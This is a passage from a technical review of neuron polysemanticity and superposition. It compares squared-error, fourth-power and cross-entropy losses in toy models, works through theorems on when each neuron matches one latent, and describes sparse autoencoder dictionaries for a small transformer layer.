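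The evidence that the advantage came from M is strong, although Shi and colleagues note that each curve comes from a single run. A hand-built solution derived from M reproduced the general pattern but not the full improvement, so the mechanism is only partly understood. The case also shows that features can share neurons even when the network computes no more ReLU functions than it has neurons.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was ReLU(x). Each feature was present with probability 0.02. Under the usual squared error, the network again computed half the features and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave a similar result.

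### Why the loss function matters

A limit on linear readouts accounts for much of this difference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a standard lower bound on interference. If a linear decoder reads n features from m neurons, and each feature's reading of itself is scaled to 1, the average squared interference between two features is at least

(n − m)/(m(n − 1))

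For 100 features and 50 neurons, this is 1/99. Suppose one feature is present at strength 1 and the network outputs s for it. If the network treats all features alike, the squared errors in the other 99 outputs add up to at least s², so the total squared error is at least (1 − s)² + s², which is never below 1/2. Computing half the features exactly and ignoring the rest also gives an average squared error of 1/2.

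When one feature is present at a time, sharing neurons can therefore at best match the squared error of dropping half of the features. When several are present, features that share neurons also disturb each other's computation, so dropping half of them probably gives a lower error. The absolute-value network also used squared error, but unlike the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, it had a ReLU on each output, which removed negative interference.

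The fourth power changes the comparison because many small errors add much less to the loss than one large error. If the interference is spread evenly over the other 99 outputs, the loss is (1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99. Its minimum is about 0.006, at s ≈ 0.82, compared with 1/2 for ignoring half the features. The best network therefore outputs slightly less than the correct value for every feature, which reduces interference. The trained network's outputs also fell short, averaging 0.81 times the correct value.

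The same limit suggests why the mixing matrix M helped in the original model. When the target is ReLU(x) alone, all features contribute equally to it, so no choice of 50 output directions is better than another. Mixing makes some directions contribute more than others, so 50 neurons can do better by using mainly those directions. Consistent with this, Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that contribute most under M.

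### The code that training found

Under the fourth-power loss, each feature activated 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. The weights from a feature to the neurons it activated averaged 0.34, while the rest were slightly negative, averaging −0.02. When only one feature is present, the ReLU sets the other neurons to zero, and the decoder recovers the feature from the neurons that the feature activates.

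Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by taking the activations that one feature produced and placing them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the decoder's largest output was then for the second feature. The feature is therefore identified by which neurons are active, not by their exact activations.

They also built networks from the same sets of neurons with three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the decoder. Their loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with about 28 times for the solution that ignores half the features. Artificial sets of five neurons worked equally well if they overlapped as little as possible. The particular sets that training found therefore seem to matter little, though the remaining differences in the weights are not fully explained.

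This result is good evidence that a trained network can compute more ReLU functions than it has neurons, and that it does so with thoroughly polysemantic neurons. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary training does, because it required an unusual loss function for this architecture.

Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence on the loss in a larger set of experiments. They trained 400 small networks with 50 to 400 neurons each, most with twice as many features as neurons. For each network, they calculated how many features could be present at once before a linear readout with a threshold could no longer reliably detect every feature. Under squared error, this limit was about one feature at every width. Under the fourth-power loss, it rose from 4 features with 50 neurons to 10 with 400.

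Random, untrained codes already achieve much of this capacity, with limits of 3 features at 50 neurons and 8 at 400. Before rounding down to whole features, the trained limit was 1.42 times the random one at 50 neurons but only 1.18 times at 400. Borobia and colleagues used the same number of training steps at every width, so they could not determine whether the advantage shrank because of a real limit or because the larger networks needed more training.

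## A single neuron trained to predict the next token

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained to output a list of numbers close to a target. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Their loss depends on the probability they gave to the token that came next. This difference mattered when researchers at Anthropic tried to train language models without superposition.

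Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from toy models by penalizing activity, which raised the loss. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to do the same in language models, including training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Two features in such a layer must either use different neurons, whose directions are at right angles, or share one neuron completely. The restriction eliminated superposition, but a neuron could still be polysemantic.

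### Four features and one neuron

Bricken and colleagues explain the result with a small example. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature predicts a different next token. The network has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, so it can make only two different predictions.

The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the network assigned to the correct token. A correct prediction made with certainty has a loss of 0, and an even guess among k tokens has a loss of ln k.

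| Neuron fires for | Prediction when it fires | Prediction when it is silent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | A, B, C or D | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| A | A | B, C or D | (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | A or B | C or D | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The monosemantic neuron gives a perfect prediction for a quarter of the inputs but leaves three candidates for the rest. The polysemantic neuron always leaves two candidates, but its average loss is lower than the monosemantic neuron's. It merges A with B, so no later layer can tell them apart. The example shows that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, because merging A with B lowers the loss.

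### More features and more neurons

The same calculation works for any number of features. If there are K equally likely features and the neuron fires for j of them, the loss is

(j/K) ln j + ((K − j)/K) ln(K − j)

This is lowest at j = K/2. The table gives the loss for K = 100, along with the squared error discussed below.

| Features the neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
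| 0 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 4.55 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 4.04 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 3.91 | 0.98 |

The cross-entropy also equals ln K minus the entropy of the neuron's activity. This entropy measures how much we learn, on average, from finding out whether the neuron fired. It is highest, at ln 2 or one bit, when the neuron fires half the time. A neuron that fires for one feature in 100 provides only 8% of that. A dedicated neuron therefore lowers the cross-entropy less when features are rare, whereas in sparse coding rarity favoured one unit per cause.

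Sharing neurons still lowers the loss when a layer has more than one neuron but fewer neurons than features. Suppose a layer has ten neurons for the 100 features, and exactly one neuron fires on each input. If each neuron covers ten features, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.30. If nine neurons cover one feature each and the tenth covers the other 91, the loss is 0.91 × ln 91, or about 4.10.

### The same task under squared error

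The preference for sharing comes from the loss function. To measure squared error on this task, let the target be 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. If the network divides its probability evenly among j candidates, the squared error is

(1 − 1/j)² + (j − 1)/j² = 1 − 1/j

The average over all inputs is then

(j/K)(1 − 1/j) + ((K − j)/K)(1 − 1/(K − j)) = (K − 2)/K

The result does not depend on j, as long as the neuron fires for at least one feature but not all. With four features, the error is 1/2 whether the neuron fires for A alone or for A and B. The two ten-neuron layers also tie, at 0.90.

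The two losses differ in how much partial information reduces them. Cross-entropy falls by ln 2 whenever the number of candidates halves, whether from 100 to 50 or from 2 to 1. Squared error falls from 0.99 to 0.98 in the first case and from 0.5 to 0 in the second. Exact identification reduces squared error enough to make up for how rarely a dedicated neuron fires.

When some features are more common than others, squared error is lowest for the monosemantic neuron. Breiman (1996), in *Some Properties of Splitting Criteria*, proved this for decision trees, which sort data by repeatedly splitting it into two groups. An on-or-off neuron also splits its inputs into two groups. Under the Gini criterion, which corresponds to squared error, the best split separates the most common class from all the others. Under entropy, which corresponds to cross-entropy, the best split makes the two groups as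 equal in size as possible.

For example, suppose A, B, C and D have frequencies of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A neuron that fires for A alone has a cross-entropy of 0.61 and a squared error of 0.37. One that fires for A and D has a lower cross-entropy, 0.59, but a higher squared error, 0.40. The same neuron minimizes both losses if one feature is present in at least half of the inputs, because firing for that feature alone is then also the most even split, but sparse features are much rarer than that.

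Breiman also found that many splits are almost equally good under entropy. With ten classes of random frequencies, about 40 splits put between 49% and 51% of the data in one group. If every feature predicts a different token, cross-entropy depends only on how often the neuron fires, not on whether its features are related. This could explain why a neuron would combine unrelated features.

In other settings, training with squared error can still produce polysemantic neurons. Chanin and colleagues' narrow autoencoders, for instance, mixed correlated features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 sparse features from 64 numbers. Some networks ended up with mostly monosemantic neurons and others with mostly polysemantic ones, at the same squared error. Higher learning rates or negative starting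 biases led to more monosemantic neurons. These results suggested that better training could produce monosemantic neurons without worsening performance, but Bricken and colleagues report that later work on more realistic tasks did not support this.

### Neurons with more than two levels

A ReLU neuron can also separate the features it combines by being active at different strengths. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Brian Chen and Chris Olah give an example with three mutually exclusive features, A, B and C. The neuron's activity x is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. The output layer computes the scores x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8 for the three tokens, and a softmax turns these into probabilities, with higher probabilities for higher scores.

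| Feature present | x | Scores for A, B and C | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 0, −3 | 0.72 |
| B | 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 0.58 |
| C | 3 | 3, 6, 7 | 0.72 |

Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes each prediction almost certain. The method works for any number of features that never occur together. If feature k sets the neuron's activity x to k, and its token has the score kx − k²/2, the correct token always has the highest score. In principle, a single neuron could then respond to every feature and still bring the loss close to zero.

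Chen and Olah trained a one-layer transformer with sparse activity, and it learned a code of this kind. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, has a residual stream, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. In their model, the neurons' output replaced the residual stream, so the final prediction depended on the neurons alone. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", and no other neuron fired to distinguish the two cases. The model predicted words such as "was" or "had" when this neuron fired weakly and "acy" when it fired strongly.

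Even an on-or-off neuron can combine features without ambiguity if the residual stream supplies the information needed to tell them apart. In another sparse one-layer model, this one with an ordinary residual stream, Chen and Olah found a neuron that responded mainly to three kinds of text: "it's", "and/", and phrases such as "many of". No other neuron separated them, but the model still made suitable predictions for each by combining the neuron's output with the residual stream.

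In the four-feature example, suppose the residual stream already indicates whether the feature belongs to the pair A and C or the pair B and D. A neuron that fires for A and B then completes the identification, and the loss can approach zero. A neuron that fires only for A leaves B and D indistinguishable, which adds half of ln 2, or about 0.35, to the loss.

Chen and Olah consider such codes harder to study than ordinary superposition, so forcing activity to be sparse could make a model less interpretable. Anthropic asked readers to treat these findings as preliminary. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites them as an example of non-linear representation, but still says superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity seen in practice.

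### From the example to language models

Bricken and colleagues concluded that training with cross-entropy generally produces models that represent more features ambiguously rather than fewer features cleanly. They therefore did not believe that changing the architecture could produce fully monosemantic language models, and turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which use squared error.

The example shows that sparse activity does not guarantee monosemantic neurons under cross-entropy, but it does not show that every language model must have polysemantic neurons. Its features are mutually exclusive, whereas a passage of text can be in Korean and also contain a citation. Its features are also equally frequent, although Breiman's result shows that equal frequency matters less.

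Most importantly, the example has fewer neurons than features. With four neurons for four features, giving each feature its own neuron would bring the loss to zero. Zhou and Klindt prove a more general result of this kind for cross-entropy, under further conditions on the neurons' activity. Whether the example's conclusion applies to a language model therefore depends on how many features the model's layers need to represent, which nobody knows.

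Later language models with sparse activity have had more selective neurons, but have usually performed worse. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, let only the 64 most active units in each layer stay active, except in the last two layers. The units responded to a narrower range of tokens than units in ordinary models. In 24-layer models with 1,024 units per layer, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 11.8 to 15.0. A unit that responds to few tokens can still have more than one meaning, as a neuron for both pronouns and "diplomacy" would.

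In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) report more favourable results. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories, with 8,192 neurons per layer and at most eight active at a time. To measure interpretability, they had another language model describe each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on other texts.

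| Model | Neurons per layer | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | 0.61 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.50 |

Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand, and each responded to a specific concept, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. This is good evidence that cross-entropy training can produce mostly interpretable neurons. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model with the same loss. Children's stories may also require so few features that 8,192 neurons can cover most of them. The test also favoured texts that activated a neuron strongly, so it could miss a second concept that activates the neuron only weakly.

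They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, and the new neurons were highly polysemantic. By their measure, each new neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. This training used squared error, so the tie in the one-neuron example does not extend to narrow layers in which many neurons can be active at once.

If several neurons can be active together, combinations of them can also carry meaning. The LessWrong post *Interpretable by Construction* proposes a language model made of many small, rarely active units, with up to 12 active per layer. A commenter notes that one unit alone could mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". The commenter warns that training with cross-entropy would encourage such codes and suggests training the units to match a fixed target instead, such as the outputs of a larger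 model. The post's author agrees that such codes could arise and proposes checking whether pairs of units that often fire together have meanings that neither has alone.

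## Layers with as many neurons as features

If polysemantic neurons come from a shortage of neurons, they should disappear once a layer has one neuron for every feature. Wide layers are therefore a useful control for the toy models. Zhou and Klindt proved conditions under which the best solution for such a layer has one feature per neuron. However, several experiments show that training can produce polysemantic neurons even when the layer has more neurons than features.

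### How many neurons a classifier needs

Zhou and Klindt study networks that sort inputs into classes. Each input starts as a list z of n latent variables, and a fixed, invertible function turns this list into the input that the network receives. An encoder turns the input into the activations h of m neurons. A linear readout then gives each class a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Zhou and Klindt assume that the true probabilities have a similar form:

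p(class | z) = softmax(W\*z)

Each row of the matrix W\* holds the weights that determine one class's score.

The effective dimension n′ is the number of independent combinations of latents that the labels depend on. It is the rank of W\* after subtracting its average row from every row, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, if the scores depend on three latents only through z₁ + z₂ and z₃, then n′ = 2. With ten classes, n′ is at most 9, however many latents there are.

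The first theorem applies when m is at least n′. Every encoder that minimizes the cross-entropy is then linear in the latents, so h = Az for some matrix A, apart from any part of h that the readout ignores. The proof has three steps:

1. With at least n′ neurons, the network can match the true probabilities exactly, so the best encoder must do so.
2. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is a linear function of z in the true model and a linear function of h in the network.
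3. These two functions must be equal for every pair of classes. That gives enough linear equations to determine the part of h that affects the predictions.

This theorem does not make neurons monosemantic, because the readout can undo any invertible mixing of the latents.

### When each neuron matches one latent

Zhou and Klindt get one latent per neuron by adding further conditions:

- The numbers of neurons, latents and effective dimensions are all equal (m = n = n′).
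- Within each class, the latents are independent and non-negative, and each follows an exponential distribution. The classes are equally common, and the product of the latents' average strengths is the same in every class.
- Activations are never negative.
- The total variance of the activations within classes has a fixed value.
- Among the networks with the lowest cross-entropy, training selects the one with the lowest energy, which is the average sum of squared activations.

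Under these conditions, each neuron's activation is a positive multiple of a different latent. As in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, the fixed variance stops the network from shrinking every activation and enlarging the readout to compensate.

To see how energy and non-negativity work together, suppose that, within one class, two latents each have an average strength of 1. The table compares three pairs of neurons that all preserve the latents.

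| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total variance | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | z₂ | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ | 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ | 2 | 5.92 |
| 0.71(z₁ + z₂) | 0.71(z₁ − z₂) | 2 | 4 |

Mixing the latents with positive weights raises the neurons' average activations, which increases the energy. Mixing them with a negative weight avoids this, but the second neuron in the last row then has a negative activation whenever z₂ is larger than z₁. Negative activations are not allowed, so the first pair is the best.

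Zhou and Klindt call exponential latents sparse because most of their values are small. But these latents are almost never exactly zero, so this is not feature sparsity. The energy condition works less well for rare features. If each of the two latents is instead either on, with probability p, or off, the mixture in the second row increases the energy by a fraction 0.96p, which is 48% at p = 0.5 but only about 1% at p = 0.01. Low energy therefore still favours one rare feature per neuron, but perhaps too weakly to affect training much. With the same mixture, a penalty on the sum of activations would increase by 40% at any p.

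Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem with five latents, five neurons and 100 classes. They paired each neuron with one latent and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. With exponential latents and ReLU neurons, the neurons moved towards single latents, but slowly. Weight decay, which took the place of the energy condition, made a large difference over a million training updates:

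| Weight decay | Runs that reached a score of 0.90 | Median final score | Median updates to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

The last column covers only the runs that reached 0.90.

Using the strongest weight decay, they then relaxed the conditions one at a time. The average score was 0.994 when all the conditions held. It was still 0.968 when the latents were moderately correlated within classes, and the same when the neurons had no ReLU and could be negative. The theorem does not explain the result without ReLU, because mixtures with negative weights can have equally low energy, so weight decay probably also favours alignment in some other way.

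Negative latents lowered the score much more. It fell to 0.77 when each latent had a 10% chance of a flipped sign, and to 0.05 when the chance was 50%. A ReLU neuron cannot be proportional to a latent that takes both signs.

### Fewer neurons than the labels need

When m is less than n′, the network cannot match the true probabilities for every input. Zhou and Klindt prove that, apart from special cases, the best encoder is then nonlinear in the latents.

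For example, suppose that four classes have the scores z₁, −z₁, z₂ and −z₂, so n′ = 2. The network has one neuron, whose activation h gives the classes the scores h, −h, 0 and 0. With this readout, the activations that minimize the cross-entropy are:

| z₁ | z₂ | Best h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.23 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.23 |

In the first row, the neuron matches the true probabilities by copying z₁. In the other rows, the third or fourth class has a probability of about 88%, so a confident prediction of the first class would be a mistake. No linear function of z₁ and z₂ gives all three values of h.

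The general proof assumes that a linear encoder is best and derives a contradiction. With too few neurons, the activations stay at zero along some direction in the space of latents while the true probabilities change. If no small change to the encoder could lower the loss there, the readout must not depend on the neurons. The network would then give every class the same probability for every input, and a simple linear encoder can do better.

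This argument requires the ignored direction to pass through the region where the latents lie. Gaussian latents always meet this condition, but non-negative latents may not. For example, a neuron that computes z₁ + z₂ ignores the direction (1, −1), but the sum is never zero when both latents are positive. For non-negative latents, Zhou and Klindt assume that the condition holds.

They tested the threshold with eight latents, n′ = 8 and 64 classes, using layers of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 neurons. For each width, they compared a linear encoder with a nonlinear one that had three hidden layers, on three distributions of latents and with ten random seeds. Below eight neurons, the nonlinear encoder always made better predictions, but its advantage shrank as the width approached eight. With eight or ten neurons, both encoders matched the true probabilities almost exactly.

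This is good evidence for a threshold at n′, but the experiment measured only the predictions, not whether single neurons matched single latents. It also had neither ReLUs on the measured neurons nor weight decay to encourage such matches. It therefore does not show that polysemantic neurons become monosemantic when the layer has eight neurons.

### Do the toy models have the wrong encoder?

In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues chose a linear encoder, h = Wx, so features have overlapping directions and training could not produce a nonlinear encoder. If the best encoder for a narrow layer is nonlinear, overlapping directions might not fully describe what less restricted networks learn.

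The two results are compatible because the networks differ in where they can be nonlinear. The toy model has a ReLU after its readout, while Zhou and Klindt's network has only a softmax there, so the encoder has to adapt to the missing neurons. The data also differ. The theorem assumes the latents have a continuous density over a full n-dimensional region. If only a few latents are ever nonzero at once, they do not fill such a region, so the theorem does not cover them. The three distributions in the width experiment (exponential, Gaussian and uniform on a sphere) were all dense.

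The toy models show how features share a narrow layer when the encoder is linear. They do not show that a linear encoder is best for sparse features in such a layer, and the theorem does not show that a nonlinear one is.

### More latents than neurons

A layer can have enough neurons for its labels and still have fewer neurons than latents. This can happen when the labels depend on the n latents only through n′ combinations, A\*z, where n′ is less than n. If the number of neurons, m, is at least n′, the first theorem still applies, so the best encoder is linear. Zhou and Klindt prove that this encoder also has the same null space as A\*.

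This matters when at most k latents are nonzero at once. If no two such lists of latents give the same A\*z, no two give the same activations either. Sparse inference can then recover all n latents from the layer, as in compressed sensing. The neurons are polysemantic because there are more latents than neurons.

Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 latents and a layer of eight neurons, where n′ was also eight. They used a linear encoder and compared three ways of recovering the latents:

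- A linear decoder explained about half of the variance, in line with the ratio of 8 to 16.
- Sparse inference with known directions recovered the latents almost perfectly, whether one, two or three were active.
- Dictionary learning, which had to find the directions from the activations alone, reached a correlation score of about 0.86 with one active latent and lower scores with two or three.

When one latent is active, Hillar and Sommer's theorem implies that enough noise-free examples determine the directions, so the score of 0.86 is probably due to a limitation of the learning procedure. The layer held information about all 16 latents, but finding their directions was harder than reading their values.

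This layer is at full capacity by Zhou and Klindt's measure, but it has fewer neurons than features, since all 16 latents can affect the labels. Comparing the number of neurons with n′ alone therefore does not show whether a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Features that start on the same neuron

Training may not give each feature its own neuron, even when the layer has enough neurons for all of them. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues show that two features can end up on one neuron because of the network's random starting weights. They call this incidental polysemanticity because the task does not require it.

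An earlier report on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the mechanism in a variant of the toy model. The network has n features, at least as many hidden neurons, and a ReLU on each output but no biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. An L1 penalty on the hidden activations gives the layer a privileged basis. The loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁]

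where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights in feature i's direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The first term strengthens each of a feature's weights in proportion to that weight's size, while the penalty weakens each by a constant amount. If we ignore constant factors and interference, weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) grow and smaller ones shrink. As the feature's direction approaches length 1, this threshold rises and more weights shrink to zero, until only one is left, usually the one that started largest.

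Two features collide if they start with their largest weights on the same neuron. The expected number of collisions follows from the same reasoning as the birthday problem, in which 23 people have about an even chance of including two with the same birthday because they form 253 pairs. Here, n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair collides with probability 1/m. The expected number of collisions is therefore

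n(n − 1)/(2m) ≈ n²/2m

A collision produces a polysemantic neuron only when the two weights have opposite signs. The features then form an opposite pair, and nothing pushes them apart. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. The weights have opposite signs in about half of the collisions, which gives roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons.

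When m is close to n, three or more features often start on the same neuron, so counting pairs could be misleading, but another calculation gives the same answer. Each neuron has two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight, so n features fill a fraction n/(2m) of the places. If features that lose a place move to a random free one, both places are full in about m(n/(2m))² = n²/(4m) neurons.

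The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest, and the measured numbers were fairly close to its predictions. Widening the layer therefore reduces the number of polysemantic neurons, but slowly. With n features, the expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than n²/4 neurons, which is 16,384 for 256 features.

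As in sparse coding, the L1 penalty concentrates each feature on one neuron, but here it does not stop another feature from using the same neuron with the opposite sign. Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

The main weakness of the experiment is that features never occur together, so sharing a neuron doesn't increase the loss. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicts that far fewer neurons would be polysemantic if each feature were present independently with a moderate probability. The authors agree that the result depends on this assumption, but think it is fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. If features sometimes occurred together, the shared solution would no longer have the lowest loss. Training could still get stuck at that solution, because the penalty would push any small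 new weight back to zero.

The authors also suggest separating two features that share a neuron by copying the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing training. They do not report trying this. If it worked, it would remove incidental polysemanticity without making the layer much wider.

### Different neurons at the same loss

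Jermyn and colleagues found a similar dependence on training in networks trained without an activity penalty. These networks used 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover 512 features from 64 random mixtures of them. Unlike the inputs in *Incidental polysemanticity*, their inputs often contained several features. Each feature was present with probability 1/64, so an input contained eight on average.

Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when each feature appeared alone. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold. At low learning rates, the loss was the same, but many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

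The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which probably helped keep interference in the compressed input from activating them. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias at about −1. This left every neuron inactive at first, so they added a small weight decay that gradually moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tested, with about the same loss as before.

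However, 65 polysemantic neurons remained in each of these networks, even though they had twice as many neurons as features. With 32 input numbers instead of 64, 33 remained, and with 128, 130 remained. Together, these neurons compute an approximately linear function of the input, which adjusts the network's confidence in its outputs. A linear function of 64 numbers needs about 64 neurons, which explains most of the count, though not the extra one or two. Some neurons can therefore be polysemantic because they are useful for many features, not because of a shortage of neurons or an accident of training.

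Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons, which makes their experiment a more direct test of scarcity than Zhou and Klindt's. They compared the loss of networks that started with negative biases, and were therefore more monosemantic, with that of networks that started with biases around zero:

| Neurons (for 512 features) | Loss of the more monosemantic networks |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | about the same |
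| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | slightly lower |

This supports the view that sharing neurons is useful mainly when neurons are scarce. But the change was gradual: a large fraction of neurons were monosemantic even in layers with fewer than 512 neurons when the biases started negative, and many stayed polysemantic in layers with more than 512 when the biases started around zero.

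In wide layers, more frequent features led to more polysemantic neurons. When about 128 features were present at once, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained, and the compressed input no longer contained enough information to recover the features exactly. In the narrow toy models, which receive the features uncompressed, more frequent features led to fewer polysemantic neurons.

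The equal losses may also be specific to the recovery task. When Jermyn and colleagues trained networks to compute absolute values instead, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses, but training produced them less reliably. To produce them, the biases had to start negative and move towards zero more slowly.

### Training that stops too soon

Rare features can appear to be in superposition even when a layer has as many dimensions as features. While reproducing the original toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained networks with 20 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition when each was absent from 95% of inputs, and about 82% when each was absent from 99%.

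A layer with 20 dimensions can represent 20 features without overlap, so Bal kept training the networks in which features overlapped. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero, so the overlap had come from unfinished training. A feature that is absent from 99% of inputs contributes to learning on only 1% of them, so the network needs more steps to separate it from the others.

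Bal measured the dimensionality of each feature in a hidden layer without an activation function, so even the fully trained networks may not have had one feature per coordinate. But training time can affect neurons in the same way. When Jermyn and colleagues made some features much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had levelled off. They suspect that the networks were still learning the rarest features, which barely affect the loss. Researchers who stop training when the loss stops falling may therefore find polysemantic neurons that further training would have removed.

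## Neurons and features in trained language and vision models

Researchers choose the number of features in a toy model, but in a trained model they have to estimate it before they can tell whether a layer has fewer neurons than features. Theorists usually assume that it does. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, for example, describe a setting with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

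### A language model with 512 neurons

A transformer's neurons are in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which alternate with attention layers that move information between tokens. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. They chose a small model partly because it probably has fewer features than a larger one, so a dictionary might cover them all.

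Sparse autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the layer's activations on 8 billion tokens. They had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

One latent in this dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron is this specific to Arabic script. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity best matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. That neuron is also the best match for a latent that responds to Hebrew. Bricken and colleagues think it is natural for languages to share neurons, since a text is rarely in two languages at once. In the toy models too, features that never occur together can share a dimension without loss.

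One of the researchers then rated neurons and latents for interpretability without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at their strongest. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. This sample contained only 162 neurons and latents. In a larger automated test, a language model predicted which tokens each neuron or latent made more likely, based on a description of it. The predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

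These results are good evidence that most of the 512 neurons have no single readable meaning. They are weaker evidence that the layer has fewer neurons than features, because a rotation of the features or collisions at initialization could also produce mixed neurons.

### Sparse coding in reverse

Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to images, whereas Bricken and colleagues applied it to an already trained transformer layer, using an autoencoder. The sparsity penalty in that autoencoder applied to its latents, not to the layer's 512 neurons. The method assumes that the layer holds sparse features in overlapping directions and tries to recover them. Finding monosemantic latents would not show that the transformer itself learned by anything like sparse coding.

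An autoencoder will produce a dictionary for any set of activations, so its latents might reflect patterns in the text that the model does not use. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights at random and trained a new dictionary on the resulting activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They also examined how the original latents affected the transformer's predictions, which are not used to train the autoencoder. When they removed the Arabic latent from the activations, for instance, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters.

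The dictionary is incomplete. When its reconstructions replace the real activations, the model keeps 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides. The largest dictionary raises this to 94.5%, and Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features to account for the rest. They also avoided iterative inference because it might recover features that the model itself cannot access. The number of features found therefore depends partly on how powerful the researcher's decoder is.

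### Why a dictionary does not count features

If each of the 4,096 latents stood for one feature, the layer would have eight features per neuron. But the researcher chooses the number of latents before training. Shi and colleagues cite dictionaries with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Both dictionaries describe the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so they are relevant to superposition but not directly to neurons.

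Larger dictionaries also divide features more finely. For base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, Bricken and colleagues found one latent in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. They conjecture that the model has a definite set of fine-grained features in tight clusters, and that small dictionaries summarize each cluster.

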